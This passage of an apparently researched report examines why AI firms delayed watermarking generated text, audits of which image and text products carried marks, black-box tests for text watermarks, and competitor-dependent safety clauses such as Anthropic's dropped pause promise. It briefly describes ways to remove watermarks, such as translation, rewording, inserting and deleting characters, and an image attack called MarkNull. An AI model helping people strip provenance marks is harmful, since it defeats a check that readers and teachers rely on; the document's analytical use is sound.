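The two surveys are compatible because the same person can want every chatbot to mark its text and still use a chatbot less if it is the only one that does. Similarly, hockey players voted for a helmet rule but played without helmets.

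The last clause of the second question, about a rival, is easy to overlook. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) wrote that nearly a third of users would be put off by a detector, and didn't mention the rival in that sentence. OpenAI had asked specifically about marking text when a rival did not, which is the situation that creates the first-mover penalty. BGR's report opened by saying that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, although the respondents had only said they would use it less.

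In early June 2024, The Decoder relates, OpenAI's staff discussed the watermark again and decided to look at less controversial options. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and thought that without one the company's "credibility as responsible actors" would be at risk. After the *Journal*'s story appeared, OpenAI added its public reasons to an earlier post:

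- **Evasion.** Anyone could remove the mark by translating the text, by having another model reword it, or by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters.
- **Stigma.** The mark could discourage people who write in English as a second language from using a helpful tool.
- **False positives.** Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when people check a great deal of text.
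- **Priorities.** OpenAI had put images, audio and video first because it considered them riskier.

Some research supports the worry about stigma. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie analysed 1,500 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, at three levels of AI assistance. Xie argues that watermarks could disproportionately harm international students who use AI legitimately. This harm can occur even when the detector is right, because a teacher might mistake a correct positive result for proof of cheating.

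The same concern can also count in favour of watermarks. A teacher without a watermark detector may turn to software that guesses from style, and Dathathri and colleagues note that such software may wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others. OpenAI released a tool like this in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was inaccurate and because OpenAI feared that people were using it for consequential decisions despite its stated limits. A watermark detector checks text against a key, so it should not flag unaided writing by non-native speakers more often than anyone else's. The effect of watermarks on these students therefore depends on whether detectors replace the guessing software or are used alongside it, and on how schools treat permitted help.

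### From a survey answer to lost customers

"Use less" could mean almost anything, so the 30% is consistent with a very wide range of losses. The table shows how total ChatGPT use would change under four invented assumptions.

| Share of the 30% who act on their answer | How much they cut their use | Fall in total use |
|---|---|---|
| All | Completely | 30% |
| All | By half | 15% |
| One in three | By half | 5% |
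| One in ten | By a tenth | 0.3% |

In Example A, a loss below one third would not have stopped any firm from marking, so the firms face a dilemma in the first three rows but not in the last. OpenAI's survey therefore shows that a first-mover penalty is plausible, but not that it is large enough to explain the delay.

People who answer such surveys probably overstate what they will do. It is easy to say one would use a product less, but moving to another chatbot means learning a new tool and perhaps giving up a subscription. Respondents who dislike detection also have a reason to exaggerate, since a firm that expects to lose customers may drop the idea. And when OpenAI asked its respondents how they would react, it told them about a mark they would never have noticed and about a rival without one. Many real users would not know about either.

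Cheating students, the group with the clearest reason to leave, may also be less determined than the survey suggests. A teacher with fifteen years' experience, commenting on the Daily Nous post, argued that the vast majority of cheats don't try to hide it and wouldn't look for an unmarked model. The teacher compared watermarks to a speed limit, which slows most drivers although anyone can break it. This is one person's impression, but it fits the hypothesis that most users stay with whatever is easiest.

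There are also reasons to think the survey understates the loss. People who use ChatGPT to cheat may not admit it to OpenAI, and ChatGPT had fewer good competitors in April 2023 than it does now. In a programming blog post, *4th August 2024*, Willison (2024) argued that because several companies now sold highly capable models, a text watermark was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the firm that added it. Someone who wants unmarked text can get it elsewhere in seconds, so in Willison's view the firm loses customers without helping teachers catch cheating.

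A drop in use doesn't always reduce revenue either. A subscriber who asks ChatGPT half as many questions pays the same monthly fee and costs OpenAI less to serve, and OpenAI loses no fee when a free user leaves. But the firms were competing to build a user base, and free users may pay later. A company that sells to businesses by the token loses income as soon as its customers use less.

People may also react to a danger that doesn't exist yet. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) opens by suggesting that the days of using ChatGPT for assignments might be ending, although most teachers had no access to OpenAI's detector. A user who reads only the headline might leave anyway. Users' actual behaviour is better evidence than any of these guesses. The first large test came in August 2026, when Anthropic's plan left people "pretty unhappy", according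 to Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, and some users cancelled.

### Regard for writing that people know is AI-made

A mark can also hurt a firm's customers when readers discover it. The Decoder cites two studies of this. One suggests that people think less of AI-generated text in private messages, where they value the human touch. In the other, people given a choice preferred advice from a human even when the AI's text was of higher quality. The second result is more worrying for an AI firm because it means a better model would not remove this disadvantage. Neither result shows how many sales a firm would lose by marking its text.

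Both concern readers who know, or think they know, where the words came from. Every reader can see a visible label, but only those who use a detector will find a hidden watermark, so the results of an experiment on labels can't be assumed to apply to watermarks.

In a hypothetical example, a shop sends an AI-written email to 100,000 customers, 2,000 of whom would normally place an order. If a line at the top saying "written by AI" puts off one buyer in ten, the shop loses 200 orders. If the email carries only a watermark and no customer has a detector, the shop loses none. If a mailbox provider checks for the watermark and shows a notice to 5% of the customers, the shop loses about ten. The number of orders lost this way is roughly the number a label would lose multiplied by the share of customers who find out.

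That estimate can be too low when the writer has something to hide. A reader who sees a label at the start may not mind, but one who finds a watermark in a letter that claimed to be personal also learns that the writer was being evasive. The estimate could also become outdated if websites tell visitors about AI-generated text with notices like cookie banners, as Puccetti suggests they could. A hidden watermark that triggers such a notice works as a visible label, so results from label experiments would apply to it directly.

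People who aren't cheating can also have a reason to avoid the mark. A commenter on Daily Nous imagined a government report that was as good as any other, or better, because its author used AI, but that officials would reject if they knew about the AI. A second commenter replied that if people would reject a report on learning that AI had written it, that is a reason to tell them. The two disagree about whether readers are entitled to know, but both assume that marking would make the product less valuable to its buyer. According to The Decoder, this penalty may fade as AI writing becomes routine and "AI-generated" becomes a neutral description.

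### What would remain if every firm marked

A law that bound every firm would remove some of these costs, but the computing cost and the loss of variety between answers would stay the same. Both are small, probably much smaller than the direct cost of 2 in Example A, although running a detector and dealing with disputed results could add more.

People would also still think less of AI writing, since the officials in the commenter's example would reject the report whichever chatbot had helped write it. This stigma might even grow, because schools and employers would have more reason to check for marks once nearly all AI text carried them. Some people might then write things themselves or run models on their own machines, so a firm could still lose usage, but not to a rival company. Non-native writers would face the same risk of stigma and have no unmarked chatbot to turn to.

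Of the costs of marking, only the loss of customers to competitors that don't mark depends on what those competitors do. This cost is the least certain, and the only one that could plausibly be large enough to stop a firm that otherwise wanted to mark.

Competition can also encourage marking. When OpenAI chose how to identify its images, its goals included matching or exceeding its industry partners' commitments. It began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in early 2024, while its text watermark remained unreleased. A firm that lags behind its rivals in marking images risks looking irresponsible, and few people who generate a novelty picture need to pass it off as their own work.

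In 2024 OpenAI gave evasion, stigma and false positives as its reasons. These problems would be just as serious if every rival marked its text, so they are reasons to think the mark isn't worthwhile. The survey of users points to the first-mover penalty instead. OpenAI's later conduct fits both explanations. In October 2026 it announced a text watermark that people can still remove by translating or rewording, so the technical objection remained. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will carry the mark by default only in the EU, where the law requires it, and that OpenAI wants to learn from real use before going further. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn the mark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. The number who turn it on would help show whether any buyers want marked text.

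OpenAI could separate the two explanations by asking users its 2023 question twice, once supposing that rivals don't mark their text and once supposing that they all do. If 30% would use ChatGPT less in the first case and 5% in the second, most of the loss comes from acting alone, and a rule requiring every firm to mark its text would prevent that part. If the answer is close to 30% both times, users dislike the mark itself, and a rule would reduce demand for every firm's product.

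## Audits of which AI products were marked before the law required it

Researchers can check whether firms marked their AI products between 2023 and August 2026, while European law still left the choice to them. This is a more direct check than surveys, which can only suggest how users would react to marking.

### The promise of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments, set out in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the fifth, the firms promised to develop robust provenance systems, watermarks or both for AI-generated audio and visual content, and tools that let people check whether a particular file came from their systems. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

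The promise did not cover text or content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as an assistant's default voice. It applied only to models more powerful than the best already released, such as the image generator DALL·E 2. It also set no deadline and covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a firm that was slow to finish its watermark could keep releasing unmarked products in the meantime.

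The firms also did not agree to any inspection. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies on July 21, 2023*, adds that many of the commitments only extended precautions the firms were already taking.

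The 2023 commitment covered images and sound but not text, so firms that left their text unmarked until 2026 did not break it. The fair test is whether they marked their images and sound.

### Scores based on company documents

Eight more firms signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen firms. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from documents each firm had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

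Firms met 53% of the requirements on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Marking had the highest average of any commitment, at 92%, followed by public reporting at 64%.

The 92% average is misleading because half of the firms made no audio or image models and scored 100% by default. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% on marking while Claude's text carried no mark. The eight firms that did make such models averaged about 84%. Six of them scored 100%, and all six sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials. Stability AI met three of the four marking requirements and Apple met none.

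Even the 84% is based on what firms wrote about their products. Amazon earned its point for images by stating that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark, and Wang and colleagues did not generate any to check. Adobe earned its point for audio because its app lets creators attach Content Credentials, whether or not they do. The method can also score firms too low, since a firm that marked its output without saying so publicly would get zero.

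### Tests of 50 image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested the products directly in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. Ten came from firms that had built their own image models, thirty from the top results for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and small apps.

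They asked each product for at least two pictures. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a product refused the second, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then checked each product in four ways:

1. They read its documentation and, where they could, its code.
2. They extracted the metadata from the saved pictures and looked for any sign that AI had made them.
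3. They ran three detectors: Google's, one for an open-source watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, and C2PA's public checker.
4. They looked for a visible label in the picture.

Of the 50 products audited, 19 (38%) had a machine-readable mark, though five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Nine products (18%) had a visible label, and only four (8%) applied it to every picture without letting users remove it.

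| Where the product gets its model | Products | Hidden mark on all tested pictures | Hidden mark on some | Visible label that users can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own model (ChatGPT, Gemini) | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| A named model from another firm (Bing, Canva) | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A model the firm doesn't name | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

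Many of these marks were weak. Six products relied on ordinary metadata, which a screenshot removes. Only three (Gemini, Stability AI's DreamStudio and an app called ChatBox) put an invisible watermark in every picture tested. Metadata alone is close to shallow adoption, like a DMARC record set to "none", although the metadata still helps someone who receives the original file.

However, the audit gave every product equal weight, so ChatGPT, Gemini, Bing, Canva and Midjourney, which all marked their output, each counted the same as a little-known phone app. Only 28% of products marked everything, but if those products made 80% of all AI pictures, about 80% of new pictures would be marked when created. Web encryption showed the same pattern. The busiest sites adopted it first, so the share of page loads that were encrypted was well ahead of the share of sites.

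Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed some marks. Eight products used invisible watermarks, and six of those had not disclosed them. The researchers found these six only because the watermarks came from a public software library with its own detector. They would have counted a product with a private, undisclosed watermark as unmarked. Some apps had no download button, and saving a picture another way may have stripped its metadata. The sample included only products that people could try for free in Europe.

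The visible labels provide some evidence of how marking can put a firm at a disadvantage. Five of the nine products with visible labels let users remove them, by ticking a box or by paying for a subscription. A firm can sell label removal only if customers want it, so these sales are better evidence of what users want than survey answers. Rijsbosch and colleagues also attribute the rarity of visible labels to their effect on users, not to cost or technical difficulty. Larger companies have used visible labels selectively. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Meta applies one only to photorealistic images, while Snapchat adds a small ghost icon to its AI images.

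Hidden marks on pictures bother users much less and can benefit the firm directly. Many of the firms that used them also ran a social network, a search engine or a design platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that these firms wanted to keep AI pictures from polluting their platforms and training data, or to protect their intellectual property. The *Harvard Law Review* comment proposes giving AI firms the copyright in what their systems generate, so that they have another reason to identify it reliably. It concedes that ownership could also make a firm liable for whatever its users create, which would discourage marking.

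### Where marks get lost between the model and the user

Eight of the ten products built on a firm's own model put a hidden mark in their pictures, but only eleven of the other forty did. Many of the forty rent a model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software request pictures from another's. The model's owner may mark pictures in its own app but make marking optional in the API, or it may attach metadata that the customer's app discards when it saves the file.

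Rijsbosch and colleagues found that marks did not automatically carry over to apps built on other firms' models, though the app's owner could still add them. Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's DALL·E, and the French firm Mistral's Le Chat, which used a model from Black Forest Labs, both attached Content Credentials. Auditors therefore have to test a model's app and its API separately. OpenAI has since narrowed this gap for its own pictures with the SynthID watermark it adopted in May 2026, which covers pictures made through the API as well as those from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

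Marking is harder to ensure when anyone can download the model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include invisible watermarking in the software for some of their models, but it is usually a separate step after the image is generated, so someone running the model on their own computer can delete it. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, using the generation tool on each model's page, and found no marks on the images.

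The same problem affects text, because a person who downloads a model also chooses the software that picks each token. Meta's Llama models can be downloaded, so Meta could mark the text in its own chatbot but couldn't make everyone who runs Llama do the same.

A developer can make a watermark harder to remove by building it into the image model itself, which leaves no separate step to delete. Meta has worked on such methods. They could have a wide effect because so many apps depend on a few suppliers. Almost all the products in the audit that named another firm's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two firms built in robust marks, app owners would no longer have to add a mark, and removing it would take work. Web hosts had similar influence over small websites, many of which got encryption only when their host set it up. Built-in marks would not stop a determined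 forger, who could use an older model without one.

### Text in November 2025

The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI firms on safety, includes watermarking among its measures of current harms. In November 2025 the institute compared eight firms on watermarking of text and images.

| Firm | Mark on text | Mark on images |
|---|---|---|
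| Google | Yes, SynthID | Yes, SynthID |
| OpenAI | No | Content Credentials, but no watermark |
| Anthropic | None found | Claude does not generate images |
| Meta | None found | Visible label, invisible watermark and metadata on photorealistic images |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Yes, because a national standard requires it | The same standard applies |

Google was the only one of the eight firms that marked its text without a law requiring it. The three Chinese firms fell under a 2025 national standard that requires visible or audible labels, so their "yes" reflects a legal duty and refers to those labels rather than a hidden watermark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), AI providers in China that break binding rules face penalties including fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover and removal from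 app stores.

The comparison relied on documents, and its entry for xAI shows the weakness of that method. The Institute found no mark on xAI's images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues had found metadata in the company's images earlier in 2025. xAI may have dropped the metadata in between, or it may have attached it all along without disclosing it.

Another audit covered AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. Only three of the agents in its index supported watermarks on the media they generate, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

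### Testing text without the key

Few outsiders can use the firms' text detectors, so researchers have tried to find text watermarks from a model's behaviour alone. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test of this kind on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

A watermark favours different tokens depending on the tokens before them, and the test looks for this pattern. The auditor asks the model to copy a sentence that ends in a run of digits and then choose one of four fruits. The auditor combines ten versions of the sentence with nine different digits and repeats each combination several times. If a particular digit pushes the model towards the same fruit regardless of the rest of the sentence, a watermark is a possible cause.

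Researchers had used this test to find SynthID-Text on models they had marked themselves. It found nothing on Fable in any of ten set-ups. Desyatirikov then showed on an open model how the test can miss a working mark. SynthID-Text does not mark a word if the few tokens before it also came before an earlier word. If the software also checks the user's prompt for repeats, the digits copied from the prompt count as a repeat, so the fruit that follows them is not marked. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

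Desyatirikov next made the model assemble a new forty-digit number, so that the digits had not appeared in the prompt in the same form. On Fable, changing the last digit moved the probability of the favoured word by 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two other Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also produced a shift of about the same size. The case for a watermark became stronger in November 2026, after Anthropic had begun to list the other two models as marked, because one of them now showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests.

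Earlier researchers had also run the original test on AI firms' models and found no marks. Those models may still have been marked, because the same test failed to detect the mark on Fable. People can also mistake other features of a text for a mark. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in 2025 users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output and suspected covert marking, but OpenAI said the characters were a by-product of training.

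### Why images and audio came first

Google launched SynthID for its image generator Imagen in the months after the White House meeting and brought it to Gemini's text in 2024. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that it also covers Veo, Google's video generator, and Lyria, its music generator. OpenAI first added Content Credentials to images in 2024 and later to its video generator Sora, which also used visible watermarks. OpenAI put an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its tool for synthetic speech.

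In May 2026 OpenAI adopted Google's watermark for images, and on 31 July it extended the watermark to audio. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) mentions a similar Google partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI said it made the May change because files easily lose their metadata, and did not mention European law. But the law was due to apply in August, so a firm preparing to comply would have done much the same. In July legislators gave products already on sale until 2 December to comply, according to *Watermarking* (2026). The image credentials of 2024 are therefore better evidence of voluntary marking than the watermarks of 2026.

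Text is harder to mark than images. A 1,024-by-1,024 image has more than a million pixels in which to hide a signal, while a 200-word answer has fewer than 300 tokens and loses any metadata once someone copies it. Firms also already had a common standard for images, C2PA, and the 2023 commitment covered images and audio but not text.

In 2024 OpenAI gave its images credentials that a screenshot removes, while withholding a text watermark that was harder to remove. Technical difficulty does not explain holding back a watermark that already worked. Watermarks added to an image's pixels aren't permanent either. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes an attack called MarkNull that can strip them from AI images.

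False accusations are a better reason to treat text differently, since Content Credentials cause almost none. The risk of false accusations could make a careful firm hesitate even if it expected to lose no customers.

OpenAI's image watermark has no regional limit, but ChatGPT's text carries a mark by default only in the EU. Technical limits alone don't explain this difference, because paraphrasing removes a text watermark just as easily outside the EU, and false positives do as much harm there. A first-mover penalty or doubt about the mark's value could explain it, as either could explain OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text watermark.

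Google's marking of Gemini's text is weak evidence of how many users would leave over marking, because in November 2025 Google still limited its online detector to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, who had to join a waiting list.

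## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Marking is one of the cheaper safety measures AI firms have endorsed. Several firms have also published policies on far more expensive ones, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile government, or not training it until its safeguards are ready. Some of these policies set out what the firm may do if its rivals take less care, so they help test whether the first-mover penalty matters beyond watermarks.

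### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as giving someone with a basic science degree real help in making a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

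Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still included the promise. It also committed the company to withdraw a released model, or delete a stored one, if it couldn't protect the model adequately. Anthropic expected quick interim measures to make such steps rare. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
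|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more capable model | Anthropic "will pause training" until they are | No general duty to pause |
| A rival goes ahead without adequate safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own | Anthropic may go ahead, but must publish its reasoning |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements that Anthropic must meet first | Public goals that are "not hard commitments", plus recommendations for the whole industry |

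The old promise already had an exception, shown in the second row. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it weakened them, Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a duty to delay in two scenarios, both involving models powerful enough to speed up research dramatically. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must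 delay until it matches them. Neither duty applies if even one competitor has such a model and has not contained the risk.

### Reasons and objections

Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument makes a stronger claim than the first-mover penalty. In the four-firm dilemma, a firm that marks alone loses money but still does the public some good, whereas Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

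Some of the other reasons Anthropic (2026) gave would apply even to a firm with no competitors. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. The strongest security level described by the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That help is a missing complement, as a detector is for a watermark. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

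Anthropic's executives put more weight on what rivals do. One told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other laboratories kept going, as Qi (2026) recounts in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*.

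The company had met its third level of safeguards alone, at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels it expected to be very hard to meet alone. One would expect that timing either from a first-mover penalty or from a firm that had honestly discovered that its plan wouldn't work. The penalty would explain it because a firm can easily keep a promise until doing so becomes a burden.

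Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and Mowshowitz asks why any other firm should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

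The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is only partly fair. Its board could always amend the policy, and the company had warned in the footnote that rivals' behaviour might lead it to lower its standards. But those provisions also made the original promise weaker than it looked. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version simply as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't in place, and most readers probably took it that way.

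### Similar clauses elsewhere

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a safety policy that depends partly on what its competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards against a particular risk if it confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

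Google DeepMind set fewer conditions in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some measures for the whole industry, arguing that they do society little good unless everyone adopts them. It left open whether Google would follow them if other firms did not.

In its announcement, Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its own. This is evidence that a company that moves first can bring others along. However, the others copied the practice of publishing a framework, which is easy to do. A framework that loosens whenever a competitor is careless could turn out to be shallow adoption, like a DMARC record set to "none".

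European regulators have started to limit these clauses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a chapter on safety and security. On 17 July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the code, discussed what it calls "marginal-risk" clauses with the signatories. Under such a clause, a provider could consider deploying unsafe models if its competitors began to do so. The Office said a firm could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Office's account.

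Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy already requires some steps when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must describe the competition in a published risk report, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the clause quietly, but they don't require anyone outside Anthropic to agree that the rival was careless.

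The word "exceptional" could also become a problem. If one large developer released unsafe models every few months, the circumstances would stop being exceptional just when the other firms most wanted to use their clauses.

### Does stopping alone prevent anything?

The case for these clauses depends on the kind of danger. If six firms offer equally capable models and five refuse to help with a cyberattack, the attacker uses the sixth, and the five firms' safeguards achieve very little. Willison similarly objects to text watermarks on the grounds that anyone who wants unmarked text can get it elsewhere in seconds.

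With accidents, however, one firm can reduce the total risk even if its rivals change nothing. Suppose each of the six firms has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own model with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5.9%. If one firm stops and the other five continue, the chance falls to about 4.9%. Stopping alone would remove about a sixth of the risk, so Kaplan's remark that it wouldn't help anyone would be wrong. The remark could still be right if the firm's safety research would have made the other five much safer, or if its customers moved to a rival that then grew faster and took more risks.

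Version 3.0 partly reflects this difference. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendations it makes for the whole industry on sabotage by its models, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, for which its recommended defences include security against very capable thieves.

The argument against these clauses is that each firm can use the others as an excuse to relax. Suppose two firms each have safeguards worth 5 points, and each may relax to one point above its rival. If both judge correctly, neither can relax at all. But if each underestimates the other by two points, the first firm thinks its rival is at 3 and drops to 4. The second then thinks the first is at 2 and drops to 3. They continue in turn until neither has any safeguards left, even though neither started out careless or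 broke its own rule.

Firms could easily make such mistakes. Anthropic admits in the 2026 policy that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A firm that wants to release a model also has a motive to underrate its competitors' precautions. The AI Office is right to demand evidence, although how much that helps will depend on who checks it.

Even accurate information doesn't entirely remove the problem. If a third firm's safeguards are worth only 1 point, the other two may lower theirs to 2, so the least careful developer nearly sets the standard for everyone. Anthropic's 2026 policy cites this danger as a reason not to promise to pause alone, but clauses that depend on what rivals do can also cause it.

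### What firms did, whatever their policies required

A published policy is a poor guide to what a firm will do, partly because the firm decides when a rule applies. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. The company acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Someone who read only the policy would have learned little about how close the decision was.

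A company can also be more cautious than its written rules require. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July, states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment applies. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident.

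The same essay described a separate decision, which some headlines merged with the first. Anthropic had delayed the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Two months earlier, by contrast, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering launching a model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shortly after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's written policy was the same in both months.

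*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason why a firm might gain by going first. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If the effect is strong enough, it could offset some of the first-mover penalty, though the main evidence for it is his own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect exists but objects that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to race by racing to stay at the frontier itself.

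### Costs and checking

A pause sets a firm back far more than a watermark does. Google's watermark added only about half a percent to computing time. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). For a firm three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half the lead. The disadvantage also grows with every week of waiting, while the daily burden of a watermark stays about the same.

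Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors weren't worried. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors might also react very differently to a delay of a year than to one of six weeks.

Amodei's proposals give a better idea of what a firm will do alone and what it would accept if every firm had to do the same. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait. The trial may be short only because the procedure is new, but a penalty for moving first would also make a voluntary wait shorter than a legally required one.

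It is also harder to check whether rivals are holding back than whether they mark their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues could test 50 image generators from outside by asking them for pictures, but nobody can use that method to find out whether a company is training a new model in its own data centre. In Qi's model of two firms deciding when to release, a voluntary promise to wait can hold only if each firm can observe the other's commitment and detect a breach.

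Whether a promise to slow down holds also depends on how quickly a rival detects cheating. In an invented example, two firms each gain 10 a month while both keep to a slowdown, and each month the arrangement has a 5% chance of ending for unrelated reasons. Keeping the promise is worth 200 on average. A firm that secretly breaks it makes 30 a month until its rival finds out, and nothing afterwards. If discovery takes seven months, cheating is worth about 181 and the promise holds, but at eight months cheating is worth about 202 and the promise fails.

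Inspectors inside the companies could shorten that delay. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, "employee-like access", and Amodei wants the law to require the same of other developers. Until it does, Anthropic's evaluators can reassure competitors about Anthropic without giving the company any information about those competitors.

The form of a legal pause would also matter. Qi finds that a fixed waiting period before release can backfire if developers must stop improving a model once the wait begins. Two firms that would have released in month ten but must now wait two months would freeze their models in month eight and release worse models on the same date. A minimum safety standard avoids this, because a firm gains nothing by finishing early with a model that fails. Amodei likewise prefers rules that block a new model until its safeguards are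 ready over rules that limit computing power for research. Qi's result assumes that more development always makes a model safer, but at the frontier more training can also make a model more dangerous.

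## What firms did when the law required marking

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required AI firms to mark what their products generate, including text. A rule that binds every competitor is the usual remedy for a first-mover penalty. How firms complied is therefore evidence about whether that penalty had been holding them back. Anthropic marked Claude's text worldwide. Before the law applied, the newsletter writer mvidmar had listed Google as the only operator with a text watermark in production. For a few months, users outside Europe could therefore choose between marked and unmarked chatbots.

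### What Article 50 requires

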